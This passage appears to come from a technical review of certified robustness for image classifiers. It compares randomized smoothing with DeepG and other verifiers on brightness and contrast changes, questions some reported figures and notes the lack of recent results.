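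The 45.0% is also hard to reconcile with the published conditions. With a standard deviation of 0.4, certifying a picture against halved contrast would require more than 99.995% of the votes, even without any brightness shift. Even 100,000 unanimous votes can't establish a share that high, so no picture should have a certificate. The discrepancy may arise because the software measured the range in the exponent $k$ instead of the contrast change $c$. In that case "40%" would mean contrast factors between 0.67 and 1.49 instead of between 0.6 and 1.4, and the joint figures in the main table would cover a smaller loss of contrast than stated. The code and the trained models are public, so this can be checked.

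### How fair the 0.0% for DeepG is

Li and colleagues compare their results for joint brightness and contrast changes with those of DeepG, the bound-propagation system by Balunović and colleagues. For changes of up to 30%, they report that DeepG certified 0.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures and at most 0.4% of MNIST pictures. Plain interval bounds certified no pictures in either dataset.

The test favoured DeepG in some respects. DeepG's range was narrower than the 40% and 50% used for smoothing, and its settings allowed roughly 1,000 seconds per picture, compared with 45 seconds or less for smoothing.

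However, the two methods were tested on very different networks. Li and colleagues trained their own networks on random brightness and contrast changes, but ran DeepG on the networks released with its code. DeepG's published colour tests changed brightness by at most 0.01, so those networks were probably not robust to shifts of 0.3. If an attacker can fool a network on nearly every picture, a correct verifier can certify almost none of them. Li and colleagues don't report how DeepG's networks performed under attack, so readers can't tell how much of the failure was due to the verifier.

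Their own results depend heavily on how the network was trained. They applied smoothing to an undefended CIFAR-10 network and tried to certify it for a combination of blur, translation, brightness and contrast. The result was 0.0%, compared with 0.4% for a network trained with AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered versions of each picture, and 58.2% for the network trained for smoothing. DeepG is therefore not the only method that gives zero for a network without suitable training.

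Hao and colleagues report the same figures as the earlier paper for DeepG and for interval bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the same 9.6% accuracy for the undefended network. They probably copied these numbers, in which case the match does not independently confirm the earlier results.

Li and colleagues say that they improved certified accuracy on MNIST from Semantify-NN's 74% to 97.6%, but the 74% is an upper limit, not a measured result. They derived it with Markov's inequality from an average certified brightness range of about 0.37, since $0.37/0.5 = 74\%$. It applies to brightness changes of up to 50% with contrast changes of only 5%, and the real figure could be much lower. However, Semantify-NN included clipping, which makes its task harder.

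The zeros show that DeepG, with its released networks and about a quarter of an hour per picture, could not certify wide joint changes in 2021, but they don't rule out deterministic methods in general. In the Airbus study, an exact solver proved 87% of the correctly labelled pictures safe for brightness shifts of up to 0.5, though the network was small and only one parameter varied. A fair test would train one small network on wide brightness and contrast changes, then run both a current deterministic verifier and smoothing on it. An attack on the same network would give an upper limit on how many pictures are safe. No such test appears to have been published.

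### Results from 2025 and 2026

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report certified accuracy for whole-image brightness, contrast or gamma changes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The best brightness figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet date from 2021. The best joint figures date from 2022 for CIFAR-100 and from 2023 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The best gamma figures for ImageNet also date from 2023.

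The nearest recent work doesn't certify uniform brightness shifts on these datasets. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) verifies two small MNIST networks against a "brightening attack" that, despite its name, darkens only parts of the picture, so the results can't be compared with those for a uniform shift. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* covers brightness, but for driving controllers.

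Researchers who test classifiers without certifying them now use much wider ranges than anyone has certified. Zimmerli and colleagues drew contrast and saturation factors between 0.1 and 1.9 and hue shifts from the full circle. Their brightness parameter ran from 0.3 to 1.7; they call it a shift, but a range centred on 1 suggests a factor. The widest certified contrast range in the main table for ImageNet goes down only to a factor of 0.6.

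Part of this gap comes from the choice of noise. If the smoothing noise changes only the contrast, 100,000 unanimous votes at a standard deviation of 0.4 certify factors down to 0.22. If the noise also includes random brightness shifts of the same standard deviation, the two lemmas certify factors only down to about 0.51. Even with contrast noise alone, certifying a factor of 0.1 would require a standard deviation of at least 0.6, and the base classifier would have to recognise pictures with far less contrast than those in Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests.
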